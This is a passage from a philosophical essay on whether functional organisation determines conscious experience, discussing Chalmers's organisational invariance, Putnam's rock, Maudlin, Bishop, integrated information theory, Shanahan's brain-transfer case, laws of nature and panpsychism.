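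The appeal to luck is less persuasive than it looks, because only a conscious being can find that it is conscious. Every being that makes this discovery will therefore belong to a conscious species, whether such species are common or rare. Similarly, a member of a club that admits only lottery winners would be wrong to infer from the other members that most tickets win. Pober and Schwitzgebel also argue that a division between conscious and unconscious species should correspond to some important difference in what they can do. But Block doubts this, because he thinks the underlying biology may matter even when behaviour doesn't reveal it.

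Schwitzgebel and Pober's conclusion also differs from Chalmers's. It allows that an alien with silicon in its cells could have experiences quite unlike ours, and it doesn't imply that an isomorph of a human being would see the same red. The two disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept some variation in materials, we need a reason to exclude chips.

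## What a system must do to have the organisation

On Chalmers's definition, a system has a given functional organisation only if the causal dependencies among its parts match a set of rules, including rules for situations that never arise. If the rules covered only what actually happens, almost anything would qualify. But if organisation determines experience, this definition makes what a person experiences now depend partly on what her brain would have done if things had gone differently, which some critics find hard to believe.

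### Reading a program into a rock

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. The two-part automaton can illustrate his argument. Its first example run went from 0,0 to 0,1, then 1,0, then 0,1, then 1,1. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every second. If we call its first state "0,0", its second and fourth states "0,1", its third "1,0" and its fifth "1,1", then the rock has gone through the same states as the automaton in the same order. This method works for any program, including one that describes a brain, as long as the list of labels is long enough.

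If this were enough to have an organisation, organisational invariance would imply that the rock has a headache, because some list of labels matches it with a person who has one. It would also imply that the rock feels fine, because another list matches it with a person who does.

Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels fit only the run that actually happened. If the first input had been 0 instead of 1, the relays would have stayed at 0,0. The rock would have warmed up regardless, and its second state would still have had the label "0,1". Like the two actors who had rehearsed a sequence of colours, the rock lacks the counterfactual dependencies in the table.

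Counterfactual dependencies are not enough by themselves, as Chalmers also pointed out. Mallah summarises the problem in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* using a clock and a dial that nobody turns. Suppose the automaton's input is always 0, so A and B swap states at every step. Let each of the dial's four positions stand for a different starting state, and label each combination of clock reading and dial position as follows.

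| Dial position | Label when the clock shows an even number | Label when it shows an odd number |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0,0 | 0,0 |
| Second | 0,1 | 1,0 |
| Third | 1,0 | 0,1 |
| Fourth | 1,1 | 1,1 |

If the dial is in the second position, the labels correctly alternate between 0,1 and 1,0. If it had been in the fourth position, they would correctly have stayed at 1,1. Every counterfactual is true, although the dial does nothing and the clock only counts.

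Chalmers therefore also requires separate parts. The state of A has to depend on what is happening in one region of space, and the state of B on what is happening in another. The clock and the dial fail this test because the states of A and B each depend on both of them.

Mallah thinks that some systems would still be wrongly counted as having the organisation. For example, a weighing scale could have eight weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams, so that every combination moves the pointer to a different number. If someone labels the pointer's position "1" when the number is prime and "0" otherwise, the scale seems to test whether numbers are prime. With the 16-gram and 1-gram weights on the pan, the label is "1", which is correct because 17 is prime. The label would be correct for any other combination too, and each weight has its own place on the pan. But the scale only adds the weights,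 and the person who wrote the labels worked out which numbers are prime.

Mallah's solution is to limit how much information the physical state of a part can carry. Roughly, you must not be able to work out from that state what the parts controlling it were doing a moment earlier, unless you could also work it out from the part's official value. The pointer fails because you can work out exactly which weights are on the pan from its position, but not from the value "prime". Relay B passes because, if it is closed, you can infer that exactly one of relay A and the input switch was closed, but not which one.

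Mallah's rule seems to exclude the scale for the right reason, but it is one of several proposals. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, surveys others and warns that some may exclude too much. One of his test cases is a computer that stores the state of a human brain as a single enormous number and looks up the next number in a table. A rule that distinct parts must not share material would exclude this computer, but Shiller is not sure that a human brain would satisfy it, since nobody knows how the brain's functional parts map onto its tissue. This is a bigger worry for functionalists who take the parts to be things like beliefs and desires, which may well share neurons, than for Chalmers, who takes them to be neurons.

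In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) compare four devices, using an automaton with the same rules as the relays to show how much more than behaviour matters.

| Device | Does it give the right outputs? | Does it have the automaton's parts and dependencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Two registers that update each other | Yes | Yes |
| A circuit with fresh components for A and B at every step, and no loops | Yes, for runs up to a fixed length | No, since no single component is B throughout |
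| A table that lists the output for every history of inputs | Yes | No, unless something in it plays the roles of A and B |
| A player that repeats one recorded run | Only for that run | No |

Forcing B to stay at 1 in the pair of registers changes everything that follows. To get the same effect in the circuit without loops, you would have to interfere with a different component at each step. Chalmers's definition therefore distinguishes between the two devices, even though they give the same outputs.

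### Machinery that does nothing

If counterfactual dependencies matter, machinery that never operates can determine whether a system has an organisation. Tim Maudlin used this to argue against computational theories of consciousness in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989). As Mallah describes it, Maudlin imagines a computer that operates very simply for the one input it actually receives, but would need other machinery for any other input.

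Something similar can be built from the automaton. If it starts at 0,1 and receives the inputs 1, 1, it moves to 1,1 and then to 1,0. A music-box drum with a few pins could open and close two relays in that order. We could then add a sensor that, if the inputs were anything other than 1, 1, would stop the drum and switch on a complete set of relays that follows all eight rules. With the sensor plugged in, the whole device responds correctly to every input. With it unplugged, the device can only produce the one sequence. But if the inputs are 1, 1, the sensor never triggers, the spare relays never move, and the drum turns in exactly the same way whether or not the sensor is plugged in.

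If we replace the automaton with the program for a conscious mind, a functionalist seems committed to saying that pushing in the plug can produce a headache. Maudlin found this incredible because he assumed that two systems with the same physical activity must have the same experience.

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, report an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein that supports Maudlin's assumption. A general anaesthetic presumably works by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is reasonable as an account of anaesthetics but weak evidence about experience. A drug that disabled only silent neurons would leave the patient talking and wincing as before, so doctors would not have classified it as an anaesthetic, whatever it did to the patient's experience.

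The functionalist's best reply is that dispositions are actual features of a system. A set mousetrap differs from one with its spring glued down, even if no mouse comes and neither trap moves all night. Mallah adds that idle components are never completely idle, because they still obey the laws of motion even when the forces on them cancel out, and this gives them "if-then" properties that a truly inert object would lack. Integrated information theory, one of functionalism's main rivals, also holds that inactive elements matter.

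This removes the suggestion that mere possibilities cause pain, because the plug makes a physical difference. It is less clear why that difference should matter to a headache when the spare relays could be in the next room and never receive a signal. Mallah doesn't claim to settle this. He sets the intuition that unused machinery can't matter against the intuition that consciousness should depend on feedback and if-then relationships.

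He also tries to reduce the number of cases in which unused machinery makes the difference. Suppose a monitor would force an ordinary computer back to a prearranged sequence if the computer ever departed from it, but the computer never does. The computer and the monitor together lack the right dispositions, but Mallah says we can leave the monitor out of the system, and what remains is a normal computer doing a normal computation. He thinks a computer that would blow a fuse for certain inputs it never receives may also be close enough to a normal one to have the same experience.

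But Mallah can't count every system that would show the right answers as computing. Suppose a row of switches happens to show the right answer to a calculation, and Bob would have corrected it if the question had been different. Mallah says this isn't a computation, since any row of switches could pass such a test. He doesn't give a rule for how many dispositions a system can lose before it becomes like Bob's switches, and the next argument relies on the lack of one.

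### Deleting the unused transitions

In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (2002), Mark Bishop used gradual replacement to argue against functionalism. In the run from 0,1 to 1,1 to 1,0, the automaton uses only two of the eight entries in its table, the ones for 0,1 and 1,1 when the input is 1. An engineer could remove the other six one at a time. Without the entry for 0,0 with input 0, for example, the relays would jam in that situation, but it never arises in this run. After all six removals, the device can do nothing except this run. Throughout the series, the same relays close at the same moments and the lamp is dark, then lit, then lit.

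Someone could make the same deletions in a conscious system if they knew its inputs for the afternoon in advance. The series would begin with a functional isomorph of Chalmers at the basketball game and end with something like a recording. If experience survives every deletion, counterfactual dependencies don't matter to it, and the functionalist has lost her answer to Putnam. If experience fades or suddenly stops, she must accept the kind of result she was supposed to find absurd in Joe's case.

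Organisational invariance doesn't say that a recording must lack experience, so it could be true even if experience survived in one. But it would then be hard to see why anyone should believe it. If the pattern of dependencies makes no difference to experience, then either the bare sequence of states is enough, and rocks have experiences too, or experience depends on what is physically going on in the system, as Chalmers's opponents thought.

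Functionalists can point out that each of Bishop's deletions changes the organisation. They deny only that experience fades while the organisation stays the same.

She can also deny that Bishop's series contains anyone like Joe. A man who has lost half his unused transitions cheers at the right moments and complains of a throbbing headache, but he would have frozen if someone had offered him an aspirin. Rationality involves dispositions to respond sensibly to new evidence, and on a functional account, believing something involves many such dispositions. So this man's rationality and beliefs fade along with his experience, and he isn't, like Joe, a clear-headed person who is wrong about what he feels.

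This reply is consistent, but its consequence is hard to accept. Two people's brains could do exactly the same things all afternoon, yet one person would have a headache and the other would feel nothing, because their brains would have responded differently to questions that nobody asked.

### Removing parts of the brain

Mallah answers Bishop differently, by attacking gradual replacement arguments in general. He imagines surgeons removing small pieces of a brain without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining tissue keeps receiving exactly the signals the missing pieces would have sent, so it behaves as if nothing had happened.

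Eventually only a few cells remain, and then none, so at some point the patient must have only part of his original experience. But the tissue he still has is doing just what it would have done anyway, so he never notices any loss. Mallah concludes that people are not necessarily good judges of their own experience. If so, it is not absurd for a person's experience to fade unnoticed when surgeons replace the missing pieces with recordings, and Bishop's argument fails.

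Chalmers's argument about Joe fails for the same reason, as Mallah accepts. Mallah defends functionalism against Bishop by giving up one of the best-known arguments for it.

Chalmers might reply that the patient's organisation changes as he loses tissue, so his case, like Bishop's, falls outside the premise. This reply works when the surgeons remove tissue from all over the brain, because the patient also loses his ability to reason and believe. It works less well if they remove only the visual areas. The tissue he reasons with then keeps all its dispositions, and he sincerely believes that he is looking at bright red uniforms. If visual experience depends on processing in the visual areas, he is rational but badly wrong about his experience.

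To avoid this, Chalmers could say that the patient still sees red, because the lucky signals affect the rest of his brain as signals from the visual areas would. People accept something similar about a brain in a vat, which could presumably see without eyes. But Chalmers would then have to hold that the visual areas only supply signals, and that the experience arises where the brain uses them. That view fits the global workspace theory better than it fits Lamme's local theory. A functionalist who prefers a local theory has to admit that a rational person could be as wrong about his vision as Joe is.

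### Whether a simulation has the organisation

Robot's chips are separate devices wired together as neurons are. An ordinary computer that simulates a brain is more like the clerk with his notebooks, since a few processors update a huge number of stored values. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that the simulated pattern of cause and effect is really present in such a machine. Each neuron corresponds to something in the hardware, such as a set of voltages in memory, and these voltages depend on one another as the states of the neurons do.

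Kanai and Ma address the objection that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. They reply that this shows only that a simulation fails to reproduce some properties of its target. If experience depends on a substance or a field, a simulated brain may lack it, just as simulated water lacks wetness. But if experience depends on causal organisation, the question is whether the computer has that organisation, and calling it a simulation doesn't answer this. They don't claim that any existing computer has it.

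A computer can store the two-part automaton's A and B in two memory cells. On each cycle, the processor reads both cells and the input, works out the new values and writes them back. If you flipped the bit in B's cell, A's next value would change, as the rules require. So the cells have all eight dependencies.

But the computer updates the cells one at a time. Suppose the cells hold 0,1 and the input is 0, so that the next state should be 1,0. If the processor writes A's new value first, the cells briefly hold 1,1, a state the automaton never enters on this run. The processor also needs a spare cell to store A's old value, or it will calculate B wrongly. With a hundred billion neurons in place of two cells, the memory would nearly always contain a mixture of old and new values. To find the brain's organisation in the machine, one has to ignore these mixtures and look only at the end of each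 cycle. Mallah's criteria allow this, since they don't require every physical state of a machine to correspond to a state of the program.

Chalmers's definition doesn't require one part to affect another directly. Neurons themselves affect each other indirectly, through a series of chemical steps. So by his definition, a fast enough computer with the right program could be a functional isomorph of a brain. Anyone who denies this needs a stricter account of causal organisation.

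### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, provides one. It identifies a system's experience with the way its physical parts constrain their own past and future as a whole. Moon and Pae explain the basic calculation in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), and the relays can illustrate a simplified form of it.

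Suppose again that the input is always 0, so each relay takes the other's previous state. If the pair is now at 1,0, it must have been at 0,1 just before, so its present state narrows four possible pasts down to one. If random signals then replace the connections between the relays, you can infer nothing about A's past from A's present state, and the same goes for B. All the information therefore belonged to the pair as a whole. If each relay had kept its own state, the pair's present state would still have narrowed four pasts down to one, but cutting the connections would have made no difference.

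For a larger system, Φ (phi) is the amount of information lost when the system is cut where the loss is smallest. According to the theory, Φ measures how conscious the system is, and when sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest Φ is conscious.

A circuit without loops has a Φ of zero, so on this theory a machine without loops could do everything we do and experience nothing. Moon and Pae object that this makes it mysterious what experience is for and why it evolved. The objection applies to any view on which an unconscious system could behave as we do. It also doesn't show that the theory conflicts with organisational invariance, because a circuit without loops has different parts and dependencies from a brain, so it isn't a functional isomorph of one.

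The same is true of another example from the theory, which Campero and colleagues reproduce. Three networks each have three on-off units, and so eight possible overall states. Each network counts its inputs and produces an output after eight, and all three go through the same cycle of overall states. But their units are connected differently. One network forms a single whole with a high Φ, another forms a whole with a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller systems. The networks have the same organisation if each is treated as one part with eight states, but not at the level of their units, so Chalmers can accept that they might differ in experience.

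His view and the theory even agree about some silicon brains. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense we are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* accordingly separates the theory from both biological naturalism and computational functionalism.

The disagreement is about simulation. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network of on-off units with a simple stored-program computer that simulates it. Kanai and Ma summarise the computer as fully functionally equivalent to the network but, as the theory implies, not equivalent in experience.

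Integrated information theory considers many ways of dividing a system into parts, so Chalmers has asked its supporters why it doesn't find a simulated network's structure inside the computer running the simulation. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ stays low at every level of description, because the simulated units affect one another only through underlying components such as a serial processor. Each transistor in a computer depends on just a few others, whatever program is running, so the theory divides the machine into many small systems with hardly any Φ.

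The comparison by Findlay and colleagues is valuable because it shows precisely what the theory implies about simulations, but it isn't independent evidence that they lack experience. A functionalist can accept every calculation and still deny that Φ measures experience. She can also ask why it should matter that one simulated neuron influences another through a shared processor, if the dependency between them is just as reliable.

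### Moving a brain onto a computer

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adapts gradual replacement to challenge integrated information theory. He imagines tiny robots that send each neuron's input to an external computer, which works out the neuron's response and sends it back. When two connected neurons are both on the computer, the connection between them moves there too, and eventually the whole brain is software. Shanahan doesn't replace the neurons with separate chips because the chips could preserve the physical feedback loops that give the brain its high Φ.

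Shanahan makes Tononi the unwitting patient and calls the result Twin Tononi. The twin keeps defending integrated information theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan revealing that all the neurons in his head are inactive. Shanahan expects him to give up his objection to functionalism, since he won't doubt the scan and can't bring himself to doubt his own consciousness.

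This shows how uncomfortable the twin would be, but not that he would be right. The theory predicts his protests, so they are not evidence against it. The same applies to the patient in Schneider's chip test.

Shanahan then supposes that the procedure is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, wipes the memory and restores the original brain. If the theory is true, nobody suffers. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would agree to this for $10,000, and bets that not even the theory's most dedicated supporter would. He may well be right, but anyone with a little doubt about the theory would be sensible to refuse. Even someone 95 per cent confident in it would be accepting a 5 per cent chance of being tortured.

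The patient halfway through the transfer is a more serious problem. Shanahan says the theory implies that consciousness fades gradually as the software takes over, which would produce someone like Joe. It might instead change abruptly, since only the set of parts with the highest Φ is conscious, and a smaller set's Φ could suddenly exceed a larger one's. Supporters of the theory cannot easily dismiss this problem, because they start from each person's certainty of her own experience. Still, the halfway patient is right that he is conscious and wrong only about how much he experiences, and a person can be certain that she has experience without being certain how much.

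Shanahan also asks how high Φ could explain anyone's knowledge that she is conscious. People don't measure their own Φ before saying that they have a headache. Tononi and his twin say the same things because of matching chains of cause and effect, and Φ plays no part in either chain. Shanahan admits that functionalism has a similar difficulty, since people don't inspect their own functional organisation either. He concludes that we should stop asking what consciousness really is and wait to see how we treat such machines when we meet them, but how we come to treat a machine won't tell us whether it was in pain.

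### Doubts about functionalism and doubts about hardware

Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by level and degree of force, which helps keep these disputes apart. An objection can concern what a system computes (level 1), the method it uses (level 2) or its physical make-up (level 3). A degree 1 objection challenges computational functionalism without ruling out conscious digital machines. If correct, a degree 2 objection would make such machines unlikely in practice, and a degree 3 objection would make them impossible. The table gives six of the fourteen, and the last column adds what each would mean for organisational invariance.

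| Objection | Level | Degree | Does it count against organisational invariance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought is uncomputable | 1 | 3 | No, but no digital computer would be an isomorph |
| Experience depends on physical timing | 2 | 1 | No, if timing is part of the organisation |
| Experience requires analogue processing | 2 | 3 | Only if a digital system could be an isomorph |
| Experience depends only on what actually happens | 3 | 1 | Not directly, but it undermines the reason for believing it |
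| Experience depends on integrated information | 3 | 3 | Yes, if a simulation is an isomorph |
| Brains are too complex and too intertwined with their biology | 3 | 2 | No, but isomorphs may be very rare |

One can therefore accept functionalism and still think that no digital computer will ever be conscious, for example because the relevant processes in the brain are analogue. One can also reject functionalism and think that some digital machines could be conscious, if their hardware meets conditions unrelated to computation. Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about which objections succeed, and their classification is not meant to settle this.

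Shiller examines doubts about computer hardware that a functionalist could share. Neurons in a brain act on one another, but the numbers that represent a network's activity in a computer sit in memory until a processor fetches and changes them. The computer may store the same part of the network in different places at different times, and nothing about the stored bits marks where one part ends and the next begins. Computers are also fragile, since changing a single bit can wreck a program, whereas one extra firing of a neuron rarely matters. Shiller suspects that a system's parts need some kind of physical unity for it to have an organisation in the sense that matters to experience, but he is ambivalent about most of the specific conditions these doubts suggest.

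Chalmers can't dismiss such conditions on principle, because he needed some of his own to exclude the clock and the dial. But he can test them with Joe. Suppose all of Joe's neurons have been replaced by chips that store their own states, and engineers move these states one at a time into a shared memory that a single fast processor updates. If states that are only stored in memory can't support experience, Joe's headache should fade while he complains that it is throbbing. A functionalist who has used Mallah's argument to answer Bishop can't object to this result, because she has already accepted that experience can fade without anyone noticing.

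## What is lost by appealing to lawful possibility

Nobody has built Joe, Robot or a computer that simulates a whole human brain, and perhaps nobody ever will. Organisational invariance still applies to them, because it covers every system that the laws of nature permit. The full principle is that for any two systems x and y that the laws permit, if x is conscious and y is a functional isomorph of x, then y's experiences are qualitatively identical to x's.

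The evidence comes from a much smaller range of systems than the thesis covers. Nobody has observed two animals known to be functional isomorphs at the level of neurons. Even identical twins have differently connected brains. The nearest observed case is one person's brain before and after some of its molecules have been replaced, and the replacements are the same kind of material. Experience does change when brain activity changes, as it does under an anaesthetic. This fits the thesis, but it fits equally well with the view that experience depends on neural activity.

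A claim can reasonably go beyond the observed cases. Physicists can calculate that a ball of gold a kilometre across would weigh about ten billion tonnes, although nobody will ever weigh one, because people have weighed lumps of gold of many sizes and always found the weight proportional to the volume. The brains studied so far have varied in size, wiring and species, but all of them were made of living cells. The thesis also covers systems that aren't made of living cells, so it goes beyond the evidence in exactly the respect in which the evidence has never varied.

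### If there are no silicon cases

Suppose Cao is right that only a neuron can do everything a neuron does, and that the laws of nature therefore rule out a silicon isomorph of a human being. The thesis would then hold for silicon isomorphs, but only because none could exist.

Tooley (1977), in *The Nature of Laws*, gives the example of the statement that any two gold balls over eight miles across will turn red if they touch. No such balls exist, so the statement is true on the standard logical reading. The statement that they will turn green is true for the same reason.

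The thesis covers everything the laws permit, so it isn't empty merely because nobody has built a silicon isomorph. Similarly, the statement about two enormous gold spheres is false if it covers lawful possibilities as well as actual events, because the laws permit the spheres to touch and they would presumably stay yellow. But if the laws forbid a silicon isomorph, covering lawful possibilities doesn't help. "Every silicon isomorph of a conscious person shares her experiences" and "every silicon isomorph of a conscious person feels nothing" would then both be true.

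Chalmers accepted in 1995 that if silicon could not duplicate what neurons do, silicon systems would be irrelevant to his principle. This protects the principle from refutation but limits what follows from it. He concludes that systems which duplicate our organisation will be conscious even if they are made of silicon, water pipes or a whole population, and that his arguments therefore support some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence. But they do so only if such duplicates are lawfully possible, which the arguments don't show.

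His best reply is that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems. This is very likely true, but some pairs matter much more to the dispute than others.

| Change to a conscious brain | Could the result be an isomorph? | Would a biological theorist expect the experience to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turnover of molecules | Yes, while the neurons keep doing the same job | No |
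| Carbon-13 in place of carbon-12 | Very probably | No |
| Living cells built from different amino acids | Nobody knows | Perhaps |
| Silicon chips in place of neurons | Cao and Godfrey-Smith doubt it | Many would |
| A crowd with radios | Not at normal speed | Yes |

The thesis most clearly has cases to cover in the first two rows, where almost nobody disputes it. Chalmers says it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold between some systems and no others. But a critic who accepts it for carbon-13 and rejects it for chips has a reason, since a carbon-13 brain is still living neural tissue. Someone who merely thinks the thesis is empty for silicon isn't drawing an arbitrary line either, because she thinks no silicon system that the thesis would cover is lawfully possible.

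If the laws of physics were different enough to allow a silicon isomorph, we couldn't assume that the laws connecting matter with experience would stay the same, so we can't fill the gap just by asking what the isomorph would experience. Mogensen and Chalmers both restrict the principle to what the actual laws permit, but this restriction creates a second difficulty.

### Two kinds of law

If experience is something beyond the physical facts, there are two kinds of natural law. Physical laws cover how particles move and how neurons fire. Psychophysical laws determine which experiences accompany which physical states. Organisational invariance is a proposal about psychophysical laws, which scientists know hardly anything about, although they know a great deal about physical laws.

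Suppose engineers proved from physics that half of Joe's brain could be silicon, and that he would still cheer and complain of a throbbing headache. This would show that his body, chips and behaviour were lawful, but not whether he could lawfully have only a faint headache, because that depends on the psychophysical laws. Those laws might include either of the following, where F is the organisation of a person with a throbbing headache.

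- Law A: any system with organisation F has a throbbing headache.
- Law B: any system with organisation F has a headache whose strength is proportional to the share of its parts that are neurons.

Both laws fit every human being, since the share is always 100 per cent. A faint headache in Joe is nomically impossible if Law A is true and nomically necessary if Law B is true. It would therefore be circular to defend Law A by saying that the laws of nature rule out a faint headache in Joe.

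Chalmers's argument isn't circular. He first supposes that the psychophysical laws leave Robot without experience and asks what the same laws imply for the systems in between, which is a fair question whatever the laws turn out to be. He then rejects laws like B because they would allow a rational person to be wrong about nearly everything he experiences. That reason comes from what people know about themselves and doesn't presuppose Law A. But the phrase "nomically possible" adds nothing to the argument's force, which comes entirely from the premise about self-knowledge. Someone who doubts that premise can't consult the laws to find out whether they allow Joe.

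Reasoning about laws that nobody has yet worked out has a respectable precedent. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer consider designs for perpetual motion machines, decades before physicists stated the conservation of energy in its modern form. Chalmers similarly thinks his principle can constrain a theory that doesn't exist yet. But the Academy had a long record of machines that hadn't worked, and we have no comparable record of people whose experience didn't fade when silicon replaced part of their brains.

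As Saad explains, appealing to lawful possibility also has the advantage of separating the question of which systems are conscious from the question of what consciousness is. He describes biological dualism, the view that experiences are as fundamental as physical states but, in our world, arise only from biological ones. A biological dualist can accept that there are conscious machines in worlds with other laws. A physicalist who identifies experiences with biological states disagrees with her about what experience is, but agrees that nobody in our world could build a conscious machine.

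The separation isn't complete, though. A physicalist who identifies headaches with neural activity thinks there are no separate psychophysical laws to discover. On her view, if the physical laws permit Robot, they permit Robot without a headache, since Robot has no neurons. Chalmers can't convince her that this is unlawful without first persuading her that she is wrong about what a headache is.

### What makes a law about unbuilt brains true

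Suppose the laws of nature permit a silicon isomorph, but nobody ever builds one. Chalmers's thesis implies that there is still a fact about what it would have experienced. Philosophers disagree about what such facts depend on.

According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), the main division is between Humeans, who think laws merely describe what happens, and non-Humeans, most of whom think laws govern it. On David Lewis's Humean view, the world is fundamentally a vast distribution of matter in space and time, laws are efficient summaries of that distribution, and nothing makes the matter conform to them.

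We can still learn about other histories from a summary of one. *Humean Reductionism About Laws of Nature* treats laws as picking out a range of possible histories. Each starts with a permitted number of particles, with certain masses, charges, positions and velocities, and unfolds as the laws describe. Some of these histories contain a giant ball of gold, though ours does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares a mile-wide sphere of gold with one of uranium. Probably no gold sphere has ever been that large, and no uranium sphere has either. The first fact is an accident, but the second follows from the laws of nature, because that much uranium would explode in a chain reaction long before the sphere was finished.

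Perhaps every conscious being there has ever been is made of living cells. A biological theorist thinks this regularity follows from the laws of nature, like the absence of uranium spheres a mile wide, whereas Chalmers thinks it is an accident, like the absence of gold spheres that size. Physicists can tell the uranium and gold cases apart because they have a theory of atomic nuclei, which they have tested on small lumps. Nobody has a comparable theory of experience that both sides accept.

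Tooley devised a case to show that laws can't merely be summaries of what happens. He imagines a world with ten types of fundamental particle. Counting pairs of the same type as well as pairs of different types, there are 55 ways for two particles to meet. Scientists have studied 54 of these and found a separate, unrelated law for each. In the remaining case, a particle of type X would meet one of type Y, but this never happens because of how the particles are distributed.

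It seems reasonable to believe that some law covers what would happen if they met. But everything that ever happens in this world is equally compatible with a law that their meeting would produce one kind of event and a law that it would produce another. If laws only summarise what happens, nothing makes either of these the real law. Tooley uses this to argue against Frank Ramsey's idea that laws are what would follow from our axioms if we knew everything and organised it as simply as possible.

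If nobody ever builds a silicon isomorph, the whole history of the universe could be the same whether the isomorph would have had a headache or felt nothing.

However, a Humean can say more about the silicon brain than about the particles. Tooley stipulates that his 54 laws are unrelated, so there is no pattern to extend to the last pair. Experience may well follow a pattern across people, octopuses and whatever else is conscious. If every system with organisation F that ever exists is made of neurons, adding "and made of neurons" to a summary would lengthen it without excluding any actual system, so the simplest summary might leave those words out. In that case, the law would cover silicon, and Chalmers would be right.

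But a rival summary in terms of some electrochemical quantity might be equally simple, in which case there would be no fact about whether the silicon brain would have had a headache. Even if one summary were simpler, it is odd to think that whether a brain would have suffered depends on how simply the rest of the universe can be summarised.

Tooley's own view more directly gives Chalmers what he needs. Tooley thinks laws depend on relations between universals, which are properties considered as things in their own right. If the property of having organisation F stands in the right relation to the property of having a headache, anything with F must have a headache. The relation could have been different, but while it holds, the law covers silicon systems whether or not anyone ever builds one.

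Appealing to lawful possibility explains what would make the thesis true but gives no way to find out whether it is. Tooley says that the relations behind our laws appear to be unobservable. Headaches might be related to F or to the narrower property of having F in living neurons, and every existing animal would be the same in either case.

Other philosophers locate the necessity in things themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes a view on which having a certain charge is part of an electron's nature. This view is less convenient for Chalmers. If experience came from the natures of a brain's ingredients, it would be surprising for neurons, chips and people with radios all to produce exactly the same headache. He could answer that the power to produce experience belongs to the organisation and not the ingredients, but that restates his thesis. Hildebrand's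 *Non-Humean Theories of Natural Necessity* explains that non-Humean theories differ in what they add to the world to explain its regularities. So Chalmers can't assume that every theory on which laws govern will suit him.

Tooley mentions a more modest option, which treats a law as an "inference ticket", or a licence to draw conclusions, rather than as a statement. The thesis would then permit us to treat an isomorph as conscious if we ever met one, and we wouldn't need to ask what makes the thesis true of isomorphs we never meet. But we would still need to justify drawing that conclusion.

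None of this gives Chalmers's opponents an advantage. If Block thinks that a silicon isomorph might feel nothing, he too is making a claim about a system that nobody has built, and he needs something to make it true. The same goes for anyone who says what would happen if a kilometre-wide ball of gold fell into the sea, except that physicists have independent reasons to trust the laws they use for gold.

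### What the law leaves unexplained

Even if the thesis is true and something makes it true, it doesn't explain why organisation should bring experience with it, or how much organisation is enough. It is like a law stating only that any two objects with the same mass weigh the same at the same place. Such a law would be correct and sometimes useful, but you couldn't work out from it alone what anything weighs. Similarly, the thesis only lets us infer what a system experiences from what we already know about the experience of an isomorph. An octopus isn't an isomorph of anything whose experience we know about, so we can't use the thesis to infer what it feels, or whether it feels anything.

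Chalmers admits that his principle isn't at the right level to be fundamental, and that we would still like to know what sort of organisation gives rise to experience and what sort of experience each produces. He hopes the principle will follow from a deeper theory. This is a reasonable reply, since chemists used regularities about the elements for decades before anyone could explain them. But it makes the thesis depend on whether a suitable deeper theory is available.

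One candidate is panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. Chalmers has shown sympathy for it, but in *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián argues that nobody should accept both panpsychism and organisational invariance. He focuses on a cautious version in which fundamental particles aren't conscious but have an inner nature that produces consciousness when they are properly arranged.

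Physics describes what particles do, for instance that electrons repel one another, but not what they are like in themselves. Many people can conceive of a world that matches ours in every physical detail but contains no experience. The panpsychist can explain this by saying that such a world would fit the same physical description as ours, but its particles would have a different inner nature. She can therefore accept that the world is conceivable without treating experience as something extra that has no effect on the physical world.

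In his first argument, Sebastián considers what happens to someone with a headache when surgeons replace her neurons with parts that do the same job. If her experience disappears or changes, organisational invariance is false. If it stays the same, the inner nature of particles seems to contribute nothing to it, because a neuron, a set of vacuum tubes and a person with a radio contain very different numbers of particles in very different arrangements.

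Sebastián considers two ways to weaken the principle. The first is to claim that isomorphs share only the structure of their experience, so that each shade of red in one corresponds to some shade in the other. The second is to claim only that if one isomorph is conscious, so is the other. A panpsychist who takes the second way could say that inner nature determines whether there is any experience, while something else determines what it is like. He replies that the original problem then returns. If inner nature doesn't settle what experiences are like, one can conceive of a world with the same particles, inner nature included, in which people have different experiences.

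This argument seems to overlook the possibility that inner nature and organisation together determine what experience is like. If every particle in our world had the same inner nature, organisation F could always produce a throbbing headache here but something else in a world whose particles had a different nature. Inner nature would then affect what experience is like, but two isomorphs in our world would still have the same experience, because they would be made of the same basic stuff.

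His second argument challenges the assumption that the basic stuff is all alike. He imagines a world that fits all of our physics but contains two sorts of particle, ordinary and blank. They behave identically, but only ordinary particles can give rise to experience. A woman called Marta, whose brain consists of ordinary particles, has a terrible headache. Surgeons copy the circuit that her pain depends on, using only blank particles, and install the copy with a switch.

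If panpsychism is true, flipping the switch takes Marta's pain away, and she doesn't notice. This is like Chalmers's dancing qualia case, except that the two circuits are physical as well as functional duplicates. Sebastián says that anyone who finds Chalmers's story incredible should find this one incredible too, and so should reject panpsychism. A panpsychist also can't be sure that we don't live in Marta's world, because no physical test could distinguish the two sorts of particle.

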